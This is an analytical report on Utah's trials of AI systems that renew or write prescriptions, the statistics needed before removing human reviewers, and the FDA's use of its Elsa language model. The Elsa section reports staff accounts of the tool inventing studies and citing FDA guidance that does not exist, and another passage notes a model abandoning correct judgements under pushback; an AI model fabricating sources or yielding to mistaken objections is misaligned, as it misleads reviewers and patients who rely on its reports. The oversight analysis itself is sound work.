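So far there is little evidence of benefit either. The state plans to track missed doses, patients' access to medicines, doctors' workload and costs, but it scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. After three months it had only anecdotes, including reports that patients valued being able to use the service at night and in several languages. The agreement provides for no comparison group, and people who choose an online AI service may differ from other patients. Even if Doctronic's users take their tablets reliably, it will be hard to know whether faster renewals are the reason.

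### The medical board's objection and the state's reply

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed the April letter asking the state to suspend the trial. They objected that renewals need clinical judgement, and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years. They also wanted people with medical training to review every such proposal before it takes effect.

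State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They said the trial was still in phase one, so a doctor approved every renewal and patients received the normal standard of care. They also complained that the board had bypassed the state's open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting. In Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), Pavelle also emphasised that doctors oversaw every prescription in the first phase.

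This answers the charge that patients were in immediate danger, but only if the reviewers were careful. It doesn't answer the board's deeper objection, which applies to the later phases. Phase one is meant to test whether the doctor can stop approving renewals in advance, so the fact that she approves them now doesn't show that it would be safe to stop.

In their reply, the officials made a reasonable offer to let the board examine the rates of agreement and escalation and comment on future proposals. They also noted that the office can change or cancel the trial if it misses its safety benchmarks. This gives the board a chance to influence phase two before it begins, which it didn't have with phase one. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, wrote to the board to support stronger safeguards and continued physician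 oversight.

Critics told Axios in January that people with addictions might manipulate the system to get drugs that a doctor would refuse. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely and that fixed blocks prevent the system from supplying controlled substances. These blocks would not stop someone from lying about their symptoms to get a drug on the list.

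### Missing records and laboratory results

The more difficult dispute is about what patient information the system can access. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed lisinopril in June, but not reliably that a blood test in July found failing kidneys. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) explained that a full medical record may contain test results, blood pressure readings, allergic reactions and notes from recent visits. It may also show that a patient has become pregnant, or that a specialist has stopped a drug even though the old prescription still looks active.

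Doctronic's protocol includes a question about whether the patient has had the necessary laboratory tests. The woman on lisinopril may truthfully say yes without knowing that her potassium was too high. Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues made this objection in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026. They noted that public documents do not show that the system has access to test results or doctors' notes, and wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic). A related objection in Drug Topics (2026) is that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, but the system can't.

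The office replied that ordinary renewals often happen without a full record too. In a busy clinic, a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Telehealth doctors often have no access to a patient's earlier records. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill, such as a 30-day supply, without the prescriber's permission. This is a good reply to anyone who compares Doctronic with an ideal doctor, but the office admits there is little national data on how carefully doctors review renewals.

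The office also concedes that these comparisons are limited. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know her, but a text conversation provides neither advantage. Past results also matter most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic renews, because the prescriber usually needs to know whether the patient's kidney function, blood pressure or mood has changed since the last prescription.

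The memorandum sets out three options:

- **Option A:** Doctronic may renew a prescription only if it can retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agrees to a free video appointment with one of its clinicians.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend one of these steps on the first or second visit, but a patient may decline both and give a reason.
- **Option C:** Nothing changes.

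The office recommended Option B, arguing that Option A would restrict access because 22.1 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But under Option A, those patients could still have used the service after a free video appointment. Option A would have excluded only people who had no retrievable record and couldn't or wouldn't take the appointment. Option B lets the patients about whom the least is known use the service without anyone learning more about them.

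The office also wrote that the extra protection would be modest because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes lisinopril, which requires periodic blood tests. Nonalgorithmic gives two more examples, levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. The memorandum itself later proposes blood tests for several drugs on the list. Finally, the office weighed the risks against an unreliable estimate of 125,000 deaths a year from non-adherence.

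A better part of the memorandum deals with individual drugs. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about some of them, and the office proposed these changes after consulting clinical experts:

| Drug | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide (irregular heartbeat) | Remove it from the list, along with similar drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel (blood clots) | Ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before each refill, and escalate if any answer is yes; start with 30 days' supply; require current laboratory results, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year |
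| Prednisone and similar steroids | Never renew short courses automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a doctor's visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone (a diuretic) | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

Flecainide shows why the board wanted to see the list earlier. The office says that clinical experts removed several risky drugs before launch, but flecainide was still on the list the parties signed. A specialist could have spotted this risk by reading the list, without any data from the trial.

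The proposals for the other drugs would restore part of the doctor's role. A patient on apixaban could still get a quick refill, but a doctor would see her at set intervals and the system would need her test results before releasing the drug. This seems a sensible compromise because it involves a doctor where missing information is most dangerous. The same reasoning would support requiring a recent potassium result for lisinopril, which the memorandum doesn't propose. The office also asked Doctronic to change its terms of service, some of which limited the company's liability.

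### The trials that began in October 2026

Besides Doctronic, Utah has allowed Legion Health, which offers psychiatric care, to test such a system under its own agreement with the state. Legion's chatbot has renewed psychiatric prescriptions since April 2026, covers 15 low-risk drugs and costs $19 a month, according to Social Mag's French news article *L'Utah autorise les prescriptions médicales par intelligence artificielle*. The patient's own account is especially important in psychiatric care because no blood test would reveal that depression is getting worse, but a patient may not tell a chatbot about it.

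On 5 October the state announced three more trials. Two involve medicines, and the third, by Expect Fitness, concerns physical therapy for pelvic floor problems. August AI's trial resembles Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that the system verifies a patient's identity, compares the request with Surescripts data, and screens for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. It can renew 30, 60 or 90 days' supply for stable adults, but can't start a drug or change a dose. Licensed prescribers review each refill before the patient receives it, and only in later phases do they review refills afterwards. The company needs written approval from regulators before it reduces this oversight, according to HealthDay.

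Nolla Health's trial goes further, because its system writes a patient's first prescription. Patients with mild to moderate acne scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software rates the skin's oiliness, scores the acne from clear to severe, chooses among eight topical treatments, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, though no clinician wrote it. The app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

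A doctor reviews the prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the system sends prescriptions immediately and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor checks a sample of at least 10 percent once a month. Nolla therefore moves to sampling after 500 patients, compared with 1,250 in Doctronic's agreement, although Nolla's system has to diagnose the condition as well as choose a drug.

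The faster schedule is defensible because the medicines are much safer. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. If the software mistakes another skin condition for acne, the patient may waste some weeks and irritate her skin, but a cream is far less likely to kill her than a mistaken renewal of apixaban. The scan also gives the software some direct evidence about the condition it is treating, which Doctronic's system doesn't have for high blood pressure. But the scan can't reveal an allergy that the patient forgets to mention. The AMA's John Whyte still opposes AI practising medicine on its own and doubts that such systems can meet the standards required of humans.

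Utah has strengthened its oversight in response to the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the licensing board before receiving approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions. Its results should therefore be more credible than those of Doctronic, whose own doctors did the reviewing. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators and more medical expertise. Two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have signed agreements to test AI tools and report their findings. Jim Hotaling, University of Utah Health's chief innovation officer, said he hoped the tools could improve care with "a human in the loop".

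Trials inside a health system could help with the problem of missing records, because the health system already holds many of its patients' test results. If a health system tested renewals, researchers could compare the AI's decisions with and without those results and see how many unsafe renewals the extra information prevents. That would help settle the dispute over Option A.

Doctronic's original agreement was due to expire in late October 2026. It allows a single extension of up to 12 months, which the company had to request at least 30 days before the agreement expired. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still available in mid-November, so the state may have granted the extension, but neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have announced one.

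## How much evidence would justify removing the reviewer

Legion Health's agreement with Utah, unlike Doctronic's, sets minimum scores for its chatbot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the chatbot in more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. After that, they check a random sample each month. The first stage allows at most four disagreements, and the second at most nine. But a system can meet these thresholds, which are based on agreement with doctors, without being safe.

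### Why agreement is not safety

Suppose 10 of 1,000 renewal requests are unsafe and the system approves all 1,000. A careless doctor who also approves everything agrees with the system 100 percent of the time, and 10 patients get a drug they shouldn't take. A careful doctor who refuses those 10 requests agrees with the system 99 percent of the time. The system would therefore pass Legion's second threshold if the careless doctor reviewed its decisions, but not if the careful one did.

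Reviewers can differ widely in how well they recognise adverse events. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* estimates that, among 30 reviewers, the least sensitive recognised about 6 percent of the cases in which a patient had suffered an adverse event, and the most sensitive recognised 93 percent.

An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally. Four disagreements in Legion's first 250 requests give a score of 98.4 percent, whether the doctor wanted a more recent appointment in all four cases or one of them involved a patient whose antidepressant was making her manic.

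Some measures improve when a system gets worse. Shen and colleagues tested a compressed version of the model Qwen3 that rarely changed a correct judgement when patients contradicted the evidence. But it scored only 1.06 on an index of how well models extract medical information from rambling accounts, compared with 4.98 for GPT-5. The compressed model seemed stable partly because it extracted so little from what patients said.

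A trial should count serious errors separately. An approval is a serious error if independent experts with access to the patient's full record judge that it could have caused serious harm.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the experts find no serious errors in n renewals. If the true rate of serious errors is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance at 5 percent:

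(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate is no higher than 3/n.

| Renewals with no serious error | Highest compatible error rate | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
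| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These rates are ceilings, not estimates. A system with 250 clean cases may never make a serious error, but the trial can't rule out that it would endanger 1,200 patients in 100,000. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a general formula that can be used for confidence levels above 95 percent. At 99 percent confidence, the ceiling for 250 clean cases rises to 1.8 percent. If the experts find one serious error, the ceiling at 95 percent confidence becomes about 4.7/n, which is 1.9 percent for 250 cases.

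Drug companies already use this rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could have been 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. Doctronic's first two phases also cover 1,250 patients.

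To rule out a serious error rate of 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 cases with no serious errors. Doctronic's system completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, and at that pace it would take more than 37 years to reach 30,000.

### Why the real ceiling is higher

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, that they resemble future cases, and that the system stays the same, but none of these assumptions holds in Utah.

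Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. If the chatbot mishandles a patient's kidney disease once, it may do so every time. Suppose 1,250 error-free renewals came from only 500 patients, and the chatbot would get each patient's renewals either all correct or all wrong. The trial would then have 500 independent cases, and the ceiling on the error rate would be 0.6 percent instead of 0.24 percent.

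Risk also varies by drug. Five of the 192 drugs on Doctronic's original list prevent blood clots. If requests were spread evenly over the list, about seven of the first 250 would be for these drugs. Seven cases without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 35 percent (by the exact formula, since the approximation 3/n doesn't work for such small numbers). A clean record for statins and vitamin D adds almost no evidence about the error rate for these five drugs.

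The system changes too. After doctors judged some of its escalations overly cautious, Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That is reasonable, but the tuned system would differ from the one the doctors tested. Its maker may not even know about some changes. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that it isn't always known when a vendor has updated a model. Doctronic could rerun its old cases after each change, which would catch some new errors. But if the new version asks different questions, the old conversations won't contain patients' answers to them.

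Finally, a clean case is good evidence only if someone looked hard enough for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers searched for harm, in how many patients and for how long. If reviewers notice only a share s of the serious errors, the ceiling on the error rate becomes 3/(s × n). With s at 0.65, the average in the study of 30 reviewers, 250 clean cases are consistent with an error rate of up to 1.8 percent. The length of follow-up matters because some harm develops slowly. If a patient stays on outdated treatment for years, as the Utah Medical Licensing Board fears, the renewal would still count as clean at a follow-up call after 30 days.

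### When the system should decide alone

How low the error rate has to be depends on what an error does and what a doctor's review costs the patient. For a single case, the system should approve a renewal without a human only if:

p × H < C

The probability that the approval is wrong is p, the harm if it is wrong is H, and the harm from the delay that escalation causes, including missed doses and the doctor's lost time, is C. Approving without escalation is acceptable only if the expected harm, pH, is no greater than C, so the highest acceptable p is C/H.

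*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for organisations deciding whether to fund an AI project, applies similar reasoning to a whole service. It multiplies the number of cases by the error rate, the share of errors nobody catches and the loss from each uncaught error. The share nobody catches also matters for a single renewal, because the rule above assumes the doctor would notice the mistake. If she would notice only half of such mistakes, escalation prevents half as much harm, and the highest acceptable p doubles.

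The table gives worked examples for two drugs from Doctronic's list. All the figures are invented, and they measure harm and delay in days of healthy life.

| | Atorvastatin (a statin) | Apixaban (for blood clots) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that approval is wrong (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harm if it is wrong (H) | 5 days | 500 days |
| Expected harm of approving (p × H) | 0.005 days | 0.5 days |
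| Cost of escalating (C) | 0.02 days | 0.1 days |
| Better choice | Approve | Escalate |
| Highest acceptable p (C/H) | 1 in 250 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Clean cases needed to show this | 750 | 15,000 |

The model is equally accurate for atorvastatin and apixaban, but it should decide alone only for atorvastatin. Utah's first 250 cases would be too few to justify that, even if all were for atorvastatin. The company would need 1,250 cases for atorvastatin and 15,000 for apixaban.

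The answer can change if the patient is about to run out. Missing apixaban for several days can let a clot form, so C might be a day of healthy life for a man who takes his last tablet tonight. Under the rule, the system should then approve. It would be better to send him a few days' supply and escalate the rest, since this prevents the gap and still gets him a review.

The rule applies to individual patients as well as to drugs. If a woman on atorvastatin mentions muscle pain, the chance that renewal is wrong might be 5 percent. The expected harm is then 0.25 days, more than ten times the loss from asking a doctor. To apply the rule, the system needs a good estimate of p for her, and a language model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its errors.

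*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a system that scores how reliable each of its diagnoses is. It automatically accepts only diagnoses that score above a cut-off and sends the rest to a clinician. The researchers set the cut-off on test cases to be confident that at least 95 percent of the accepted diagnoses were correct. On one benchmark, no cut-off achieved this. For renewals, 95 percent would be far too low if a mistake could be serious. It allows one error in 20, while the invented example for a statin allows one in 250.

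### One flaw, many patients

As critics point out, a model can repeat one mistake across far more patients than a doctor can, but it doesn't necessarily make more mistakes on average.

Suppose 100 patients take both lisinopril and lithium, and each has a different doctor. If each doctor has a 1 in 100 chance of not knowing about the interaction, one patient is in danger on average. If a single model handles all 100 patients and has a 1 in 100 chance of missing the interaction in all of them, the average is still one patient, but there is a 99% chance that nobody is in danger and a 1% chance that all 100 patients are.

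A small trial would probably miss a flaw that appears only in patients taking lithium. If one patient in every 1,000 takes lithium, a trial of 250 patients has a 78 percent chance of including none.

Doctors can share an outdated belief too, because they learn from the same textbooks. Models also differ from each other. In Shen and colleagues' study, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in nine cases, and in five of them the other three leading models all kept the right answer. A second company's model might therefore catch some of the first one's mistakes. But Kellogg and colleagues point out that many models learned from similar data, and recommend that hospitals check related models when one turns out to have a weakness.

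Defenders of automation can reply that if a model is wrong, the developer can fix it for every patient on the same day, whereas if 100 doctors are each wrong about something different, somebody has to find and correct each of them. Doctronic also promised the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy a log of every decision, which could be used to find patients who had already received a bad renewal.

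Kellogg and colleagues use an imagined hospital to show how a repeated error can be easier to find. The hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, write appointment notes and prepare discharge instructions. Staff notice a few missing facts in each kind of document, too few to reveal a pattern. When they combine the reports of missing facts, they see that the model leaves things out when its input is too long, and one change fixes all three uses.

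This reply holds only for errors that somebody notices quickly. A flaw that affects ten patients a day will put 30 at risk if the company finds it in three days, and 3,650 if it takes a year. Doctors might notice an allergic reaction within days, especially if hospitals know which system renewed the drug. A slow decline in kidney function might go unnoticed for years, and even then nobody may connect it to the renewal. A repair can also cause new problems, because the same fix may not work for every task.

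### Ways to gather the evidence

The safest way to begin is silent running, in which the system processes real requests but only the clinicians' decisions take effect. A large health system could collect 30,000 cases this way. Independent experts would then grade the decisions without knowing whether the model or a clinician made them, including a sample of those on which the two agreed.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) explains that the error rate of a rule for releasing answers has to be measured on answers the rule would release. Doctronic's system escalated 28 percent of requests in its first five months. Grading those requests wouldn't show whether the answers to the other 72 percent were safe to release.

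Testers can also plant unsafe requests, which takes far fewer cases. The rate of wrong approvals is the share of requests that are unsafe multiplied by the share of unsafe requests that the system approves. Suppose 1 request in 100 is unsafe. If testers plant 300 unsafe requests and the system escalates them all, then by the rule of three it would approve at most 1 percent of unsafe requests. That limits wrong approvals to 1 in 10,000 requests, using 300 test cases instead of 30,000. But testers can plant only the dangers they have thought of, and real patients may describe those dangers less clearly.

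A randomised non-inferiority trial could show what happens to patients when the model's decisions take effect, which silent running can't. Researchers would randomly assign patients to automated or ordinary renewal and test whether automated renewal is worse by more than a margin set in advance. Suppose 5 in 1,000 patients suffer serious harm with ordinary renewal, and regulators would accept up to 7.5 with automated renewal. If the two methods are equally safe, the trial would need about 9,800 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of showing that automated renewal is within the margin. The trial would also measure benefits, such as fewer missed doses.

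The outcome that the trial compares matters as much as its size. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies a "no worse than humans" test to AI that helps people evaluate tenders. The AI and human reviewers together were inconsistent in 2.8 percent of cases, below the limit of 5 percent, and the paper concludes that the process is safe to adopt. A renewal service could pass the same test and still harm patients, because the test measured inconsistency rather than harm.

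Utah chose staged release, in which real patients use the system while doctors gradually withdraw. This is quicker to start than a large randomised trial and produces evidence from ordinary use, but it needs a limit on harm, set in advance, at which the release will halt. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the plan for a trial of a procedure for multiple sclerosis, has a clear stopping rule. The investigators would accept serious adverse events in at most 4 percent of patients, and would consider stopping whenever the results made it at least 90 percent probable that the true rate was higher. Two events among the first 20 patients would meet that threshold, as would 14 among the first 250.

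For renewals, the limit would have to be much lower. If Utah would accept one serious error in 1,000 renewals, two in the first 250 should halt the trial, because a system at that limit would make two or more less than 3 percent of the time. A single error would be weaker evidence, since the same system would make at least one about 22 percent of the time, but it should still prompt an investigation.

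Someone must keep monitoring a model after its release. Kellogg and colleagues explain that hospitals traditionally monitor each AI tool separately and expect it to get worse as patients come to differ from those in its training data. A language model isn't trained for a single task or group of patients, so its failures are harder to predict. They propose monitoring each capability, such as summarising or answering questions, across every task that relies on it. Software, including other language models, would screen outputs frequently, and people would review flagged outputs and periodically check the screening itself.

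This proposal has not been tested, and Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet settled the full list of capabilities or the thresholds for raising an alarm. They make an exception for models that recommend treatment without a human in the loop, which they say need clinical testing first and individual oversight afterwards.

Random checks alone would be slow to find a rare flaw. Suppose a service handles 10,000 renewals a month and a flaw affects 1 in 1,000. A random 5 percent sample would include an affected case in only about four months out of ten, and the reviewer would still have to notice it. Reviewers could find more errors by concentrating on doubtful cases. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies how to do this while limiting the share of errors that go undetected. But an auditor learns whether a decision was wrong only by auditing it,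 so reviewers must still check some cases that look routine.

Checking a fixed number of cases becomes less effective as a service grows. In an example in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, reviewers can check 600 cases a day and catch 85 percent of the errors in them. The expected loss is acceptable until the service handles more than about 920 cases a day. At 1,644 cases a day, reviewers would have to check 1,451 to keep the loss acceptable, even though the AI is no less accurate.

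### Should a machine meet a higher standard?

One objection to requiring 30,000 error-free renewals is that human prescribers didn't have to meet that standard before they could work. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a similar argument about medical records: requiring Doctronic to obtain them would hold it to a standard that several conventional services don't meet. The objection has force because, if busy clinics make a serious error in 1 renewal in 100, refusing a system with an error rate of 1 in 400 would harm patients.

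The AMA's John Whyte wants AI systems that practise medicine held to "very high standards, just as humans are", according to HealthDay. The American College of Physicians goes further and is concerned by any proposal to let AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. Like the licensing board, it argues that a renewal can reveal problems that need a doctor. Silent running could measure how often that happens. A critic who would reject automation whatever the results needs a different argument, perhaps about who is responsible.

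How safe a system must be is a separate question from how much proof its maker must supply. There is little reason to require a machine to be safer than a human. A wrong renewal harms a patient just as much if a doctor approved it, and the rule p × H < C is the same whoever decides.

However, there are good reasons to demand more proof before removing the reviewer. A new doctor has passed exams, worked under supervision and treated patients she could examine. If she is careless, she mostly harms her own patients, whereas a company that removes the reviewer exposes everyone who uses its service to whatever the trial missed. A company must also test a new drug before selling it, even if doctors never properly tested the old one.

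If experts measured the missing human error rate for each class of drug, a company would have to prove only that its system fails no more often or more dangerously than the clinics it would replace, rather than that it almost never fails. That might take a few thousand cases for statins and would take many more for apixaban. Until a company has enough apixaban cases, a doctor should review each request for the drug.

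## Automation in drug regulation and safety monitoring

While Doctronic's system makes decisions about one patient's tablets at a time, the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug reaches the market. Most of the agency's staff now use a language model for part of their work. Drug companies could use similar models to process reports of side effects, and many want to use them in their factories.

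### What Elsa does

The FDA launched Elsa, its internal language model tool, in June 2025. The agency said Elsa could, for example, summarise side-effect reports, compare drug labels and write code for databases. Staff were already using it to review plans for clinical trials and to identify which sites to inspect first. But they had to find the relevant documents and enter them into Elsa themselves (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*).

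In December 2025 the FDA (2025) gave all employees the option of using agentic tools, which can plan and carry out several steps in a row. It expected staff to use them for reviewing applications, validating reviews, monitoring drugs on the market and inspecting factories, and for office work such as managing meetings. By then more than 70 percent of staff had chosen to use Elsa. In April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress that over 90 percent of reviewers were using AI tools.

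On 6 May 2026, the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 data systems. The agency has begun to connect the two so that staff can query its data through Elsa without uploading documents. Staff can also use Elsa to draw charts, generate documents and run agents they have built. HALO still keeps each FDA centre's data separate, according to an official cited in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026).

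Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether drugs related to a new blood pressure tablet have caused swelling of the airway. She used to collect the reports from several systems and upload them, so she knew what Elsa's summary was based on. Now she can type the question and the software finds the reports. This is much quicker, but she may never learn about a report that the search misses.

### Invented studies and the FDA's replies

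Within weeks of the launch of Elsa, the FDA's generative AI tool, staff complained that it made things up. Six current and former officials described its problems to CNN, according to PharmExec's *Can AI Accelerate Clinical Review at FDA?* (2025). Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reports that three employees said it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones.

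A reviewer quoted in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies because it cited FDA guidance that didn't exist. One invented document was believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for it.

The FDA's replies were inconsistent. Jeremy Walsh, then its chief AI officer, told a conference in June 2025 that when staff work on documents, Elsa has to give citations and "can't hallucinate". According to RAPS's *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate* (2025), he later said this applied only when staff used Elsa with document libraries and it had to cite them. Without the libraries, he said, it could hallucinate like any other language model. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, told NOTUS that language models "inherently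 hallucinate", and that the FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

Even the narrower claim is too strong. If Elsa has to cite a document from a library, a reviewer can easily check that the document exists, but Elsa can still misstate what it contains. For example, a trial report might list nine cases of liver injury, two of them fatal, and Elsa might write "nine cases of mild liver injury" and cite the correct page. A model can also cite the wrong passage, as Xiong and colleagues found. Citations also don't reveal omissions, because a fact that Elsa leaves out has no citation to check.

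The staff accounts are anonymous, describe Elsa's first weeks and don't show how often it was wrong. Athni notes that the FDA has since replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. The current version may be much more reliable, but after its release the law firm Hogan Lovells still considered it unclear how far Elsa invents citations or misrepresents findings (*FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, 2026). The FDA could resolve this by having experts compare a few hundred of Elsa's summaries with the original documents and publishing the results.

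According to the FDA, human experts currently verify all of Elsa's inputs, its analysis and how staff use its output. That would take a lot of work. A separate pilot that uses AI to black out confidential details in public records gives some idea of the scale. In one test, the software processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, according to MeriTalk's *HHS Launches Searchable Records Portal, Tests AI for FOIA Reviews*. HHS says human analysts review and approve every suggestion. At one second per redaction, approving that batch would take about 41 hours, five times as long as the software took.

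Scientific summaries are harder to verify than redactions, because a reviewer can find an omission only by reading the original. Reading all of it takes up most of the time Elsa was meant to save, so reviewers who want to save time have to check less thoroughly. One FDA employee complained to CNN about wasting time on the "heightened vigilance" that Elsa required, Futurism reported.

### What FDA staff still decide

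At a conference in May 2026, FDA officials described their approach as "human in the lead". According to Hogan Lovells, they said AI was not making regulatory decisions, but they would not rule this out for the future. Elsa's work on applications therefore belongs at the first two of the five levels of autonomy, information and recommendation.

The choice of factories to inspect may come closer to full automation. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told the same conference that AI was helping to identify low-risk sites for a pilot of one-day inspections. An inspector visits the factories that the software ranks as high risk and can see whether the ranking was right. She may spend less time at those it ranks as low risk, or not go at all, so she is less likely to notice a mistake.

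Software that ranks factories for inspection may still be worth using even if it misses some with serious problems. Suppose the FDA can visit 200 of 1,000 factories, and 20 of the 1,000 have serious problems. If it chose at random, its inspectors would find about 4 of the 20. If the software put 15 of them among its top 200, inspectors would find 15. But they would miss the other 5 and might conclude that the software had found everything. Sending a few inspectors to randomly chosen low-ranked factories would help reveal what the software misses.

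A statement by officials that AI makes no decisions doesn't bind their successors, and several of the officials behind these tools have now left. By July 2026 Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had all gone, and Tala Fakhouri, who used to work on AI policy at the FDA, told Bilodeau (2026) it was "unclear" who was governing the agency's use of AI (*The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). In September the agency appointed Jared Seehafer as its first deputy commissioner for technology and AI (BioSpace, *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*). In newer documents, the FDA (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", a term that an executive order introduced.

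### Can the FDA delegate an approval?

Congress gave the power to approve drugs to the health secretary, who has delegated it to FDA officials. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that agencies may generally delegate decisions to their own subordinates, but need permission from Congress to delegate them to outsiders. A language model is neither a subordinate official nor an outside body, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the FDA could let one approve drugs. An official could sign whatever Elsa, the FDA's language model tool, recommended. That would look lawful, but if the official didn't examine the application, the software would in effect have made the decision.

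The FDA also has to justify its decisions, and in July 2025 it began publishing the letters that explain its refusals to approve drugs, as MeriTalk notes. If a company sues over a refusal, a court will consider whether the agency's explanation was reasonable given the evidence it had. A language model can write a fluent explanation, but its stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

A defender of automation could reply that nobody can see inside a human reviewer's head either. A court examines the written reasons and the evidence, so if the reasons are sound, perhaps it doesn't matter what wrote them. This is a fair point about the letter itself, but a problem arises when the company objects. Federal law entitles a company to a hearing before the FDA formally refuses its application. A reviewer who has studied the trial can explain which result worries her and what new evidence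 would change her mind.

A model can answer objections too, but it may concede too easily, as GPT-5 sometimes did with patients in Shen and colleagues' study. A company with a billion-dollar drug at stake would argue more skilfully than those patients. The FDA would need to test how a model responds to clever but mistaken objections before using it to handle companies' objections.

Hearings and lawsuits also protect companies better than they protect patients. A company has the money and motive to challenge the FDA for wrongly refusing its drug. If the FDA wrongly approves the drug, the company has no reason to object, and the patients who will be harmed don't know it yet. Human review therefore matters most for patients when the FDA is about to approve a drug.

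Some smaller decisions are easier to delegate. Software could check within minutes whether an application contains every required table and send it back if one is missing. A company that disagreed could ask a person to review the decision, and a mistake by the software would delay the application by a day or two.

### Speed and consistency

Slow reviews harm patients too. The FDA cut about 3,500 jobs in 2025, and that June it missed its deadline to decide on sebetralstat, a drug for hereditary angioedema, which causes repeated attacks of swelling. According to PharmExec, the manufacturer said the agency had cited "heavy workload and limited resources". The FDA approved the drug in July. More than a year later, the agency still had over 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

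Makary hoped AI would do much more than make up for missing staff. In a 2025 article with Vinay Prasad, who then ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, he described a future of "rapid or instant reviews". When he introduced Elsa, he said one reviewer had told him a task that used to take a couple of days now took six minutes. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed task, and two FDA employees told CNN the following month that Elsa couldn't yet help review applications.

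Speeding up one task also has a limited effect on the whole review. Suppose reading and summarising documents takes a fifth of a ten-month review. Even if software did this instantly and perfectly, the review would still take eight months. To make the decision instant, the FDA would also have to automate discussions with the company, any inspections, and the judgement about whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

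The staff shortage is also a reason for caution, because it makes automation more attractive while leaving fewer people to check the results. Athni warns that sudden cuts could leave Elsa in use at an agency that can't reliably verify its output. Athni also worries that reviewers who rarely work with the original evidence will gradually lose the ability to notice mistakes.

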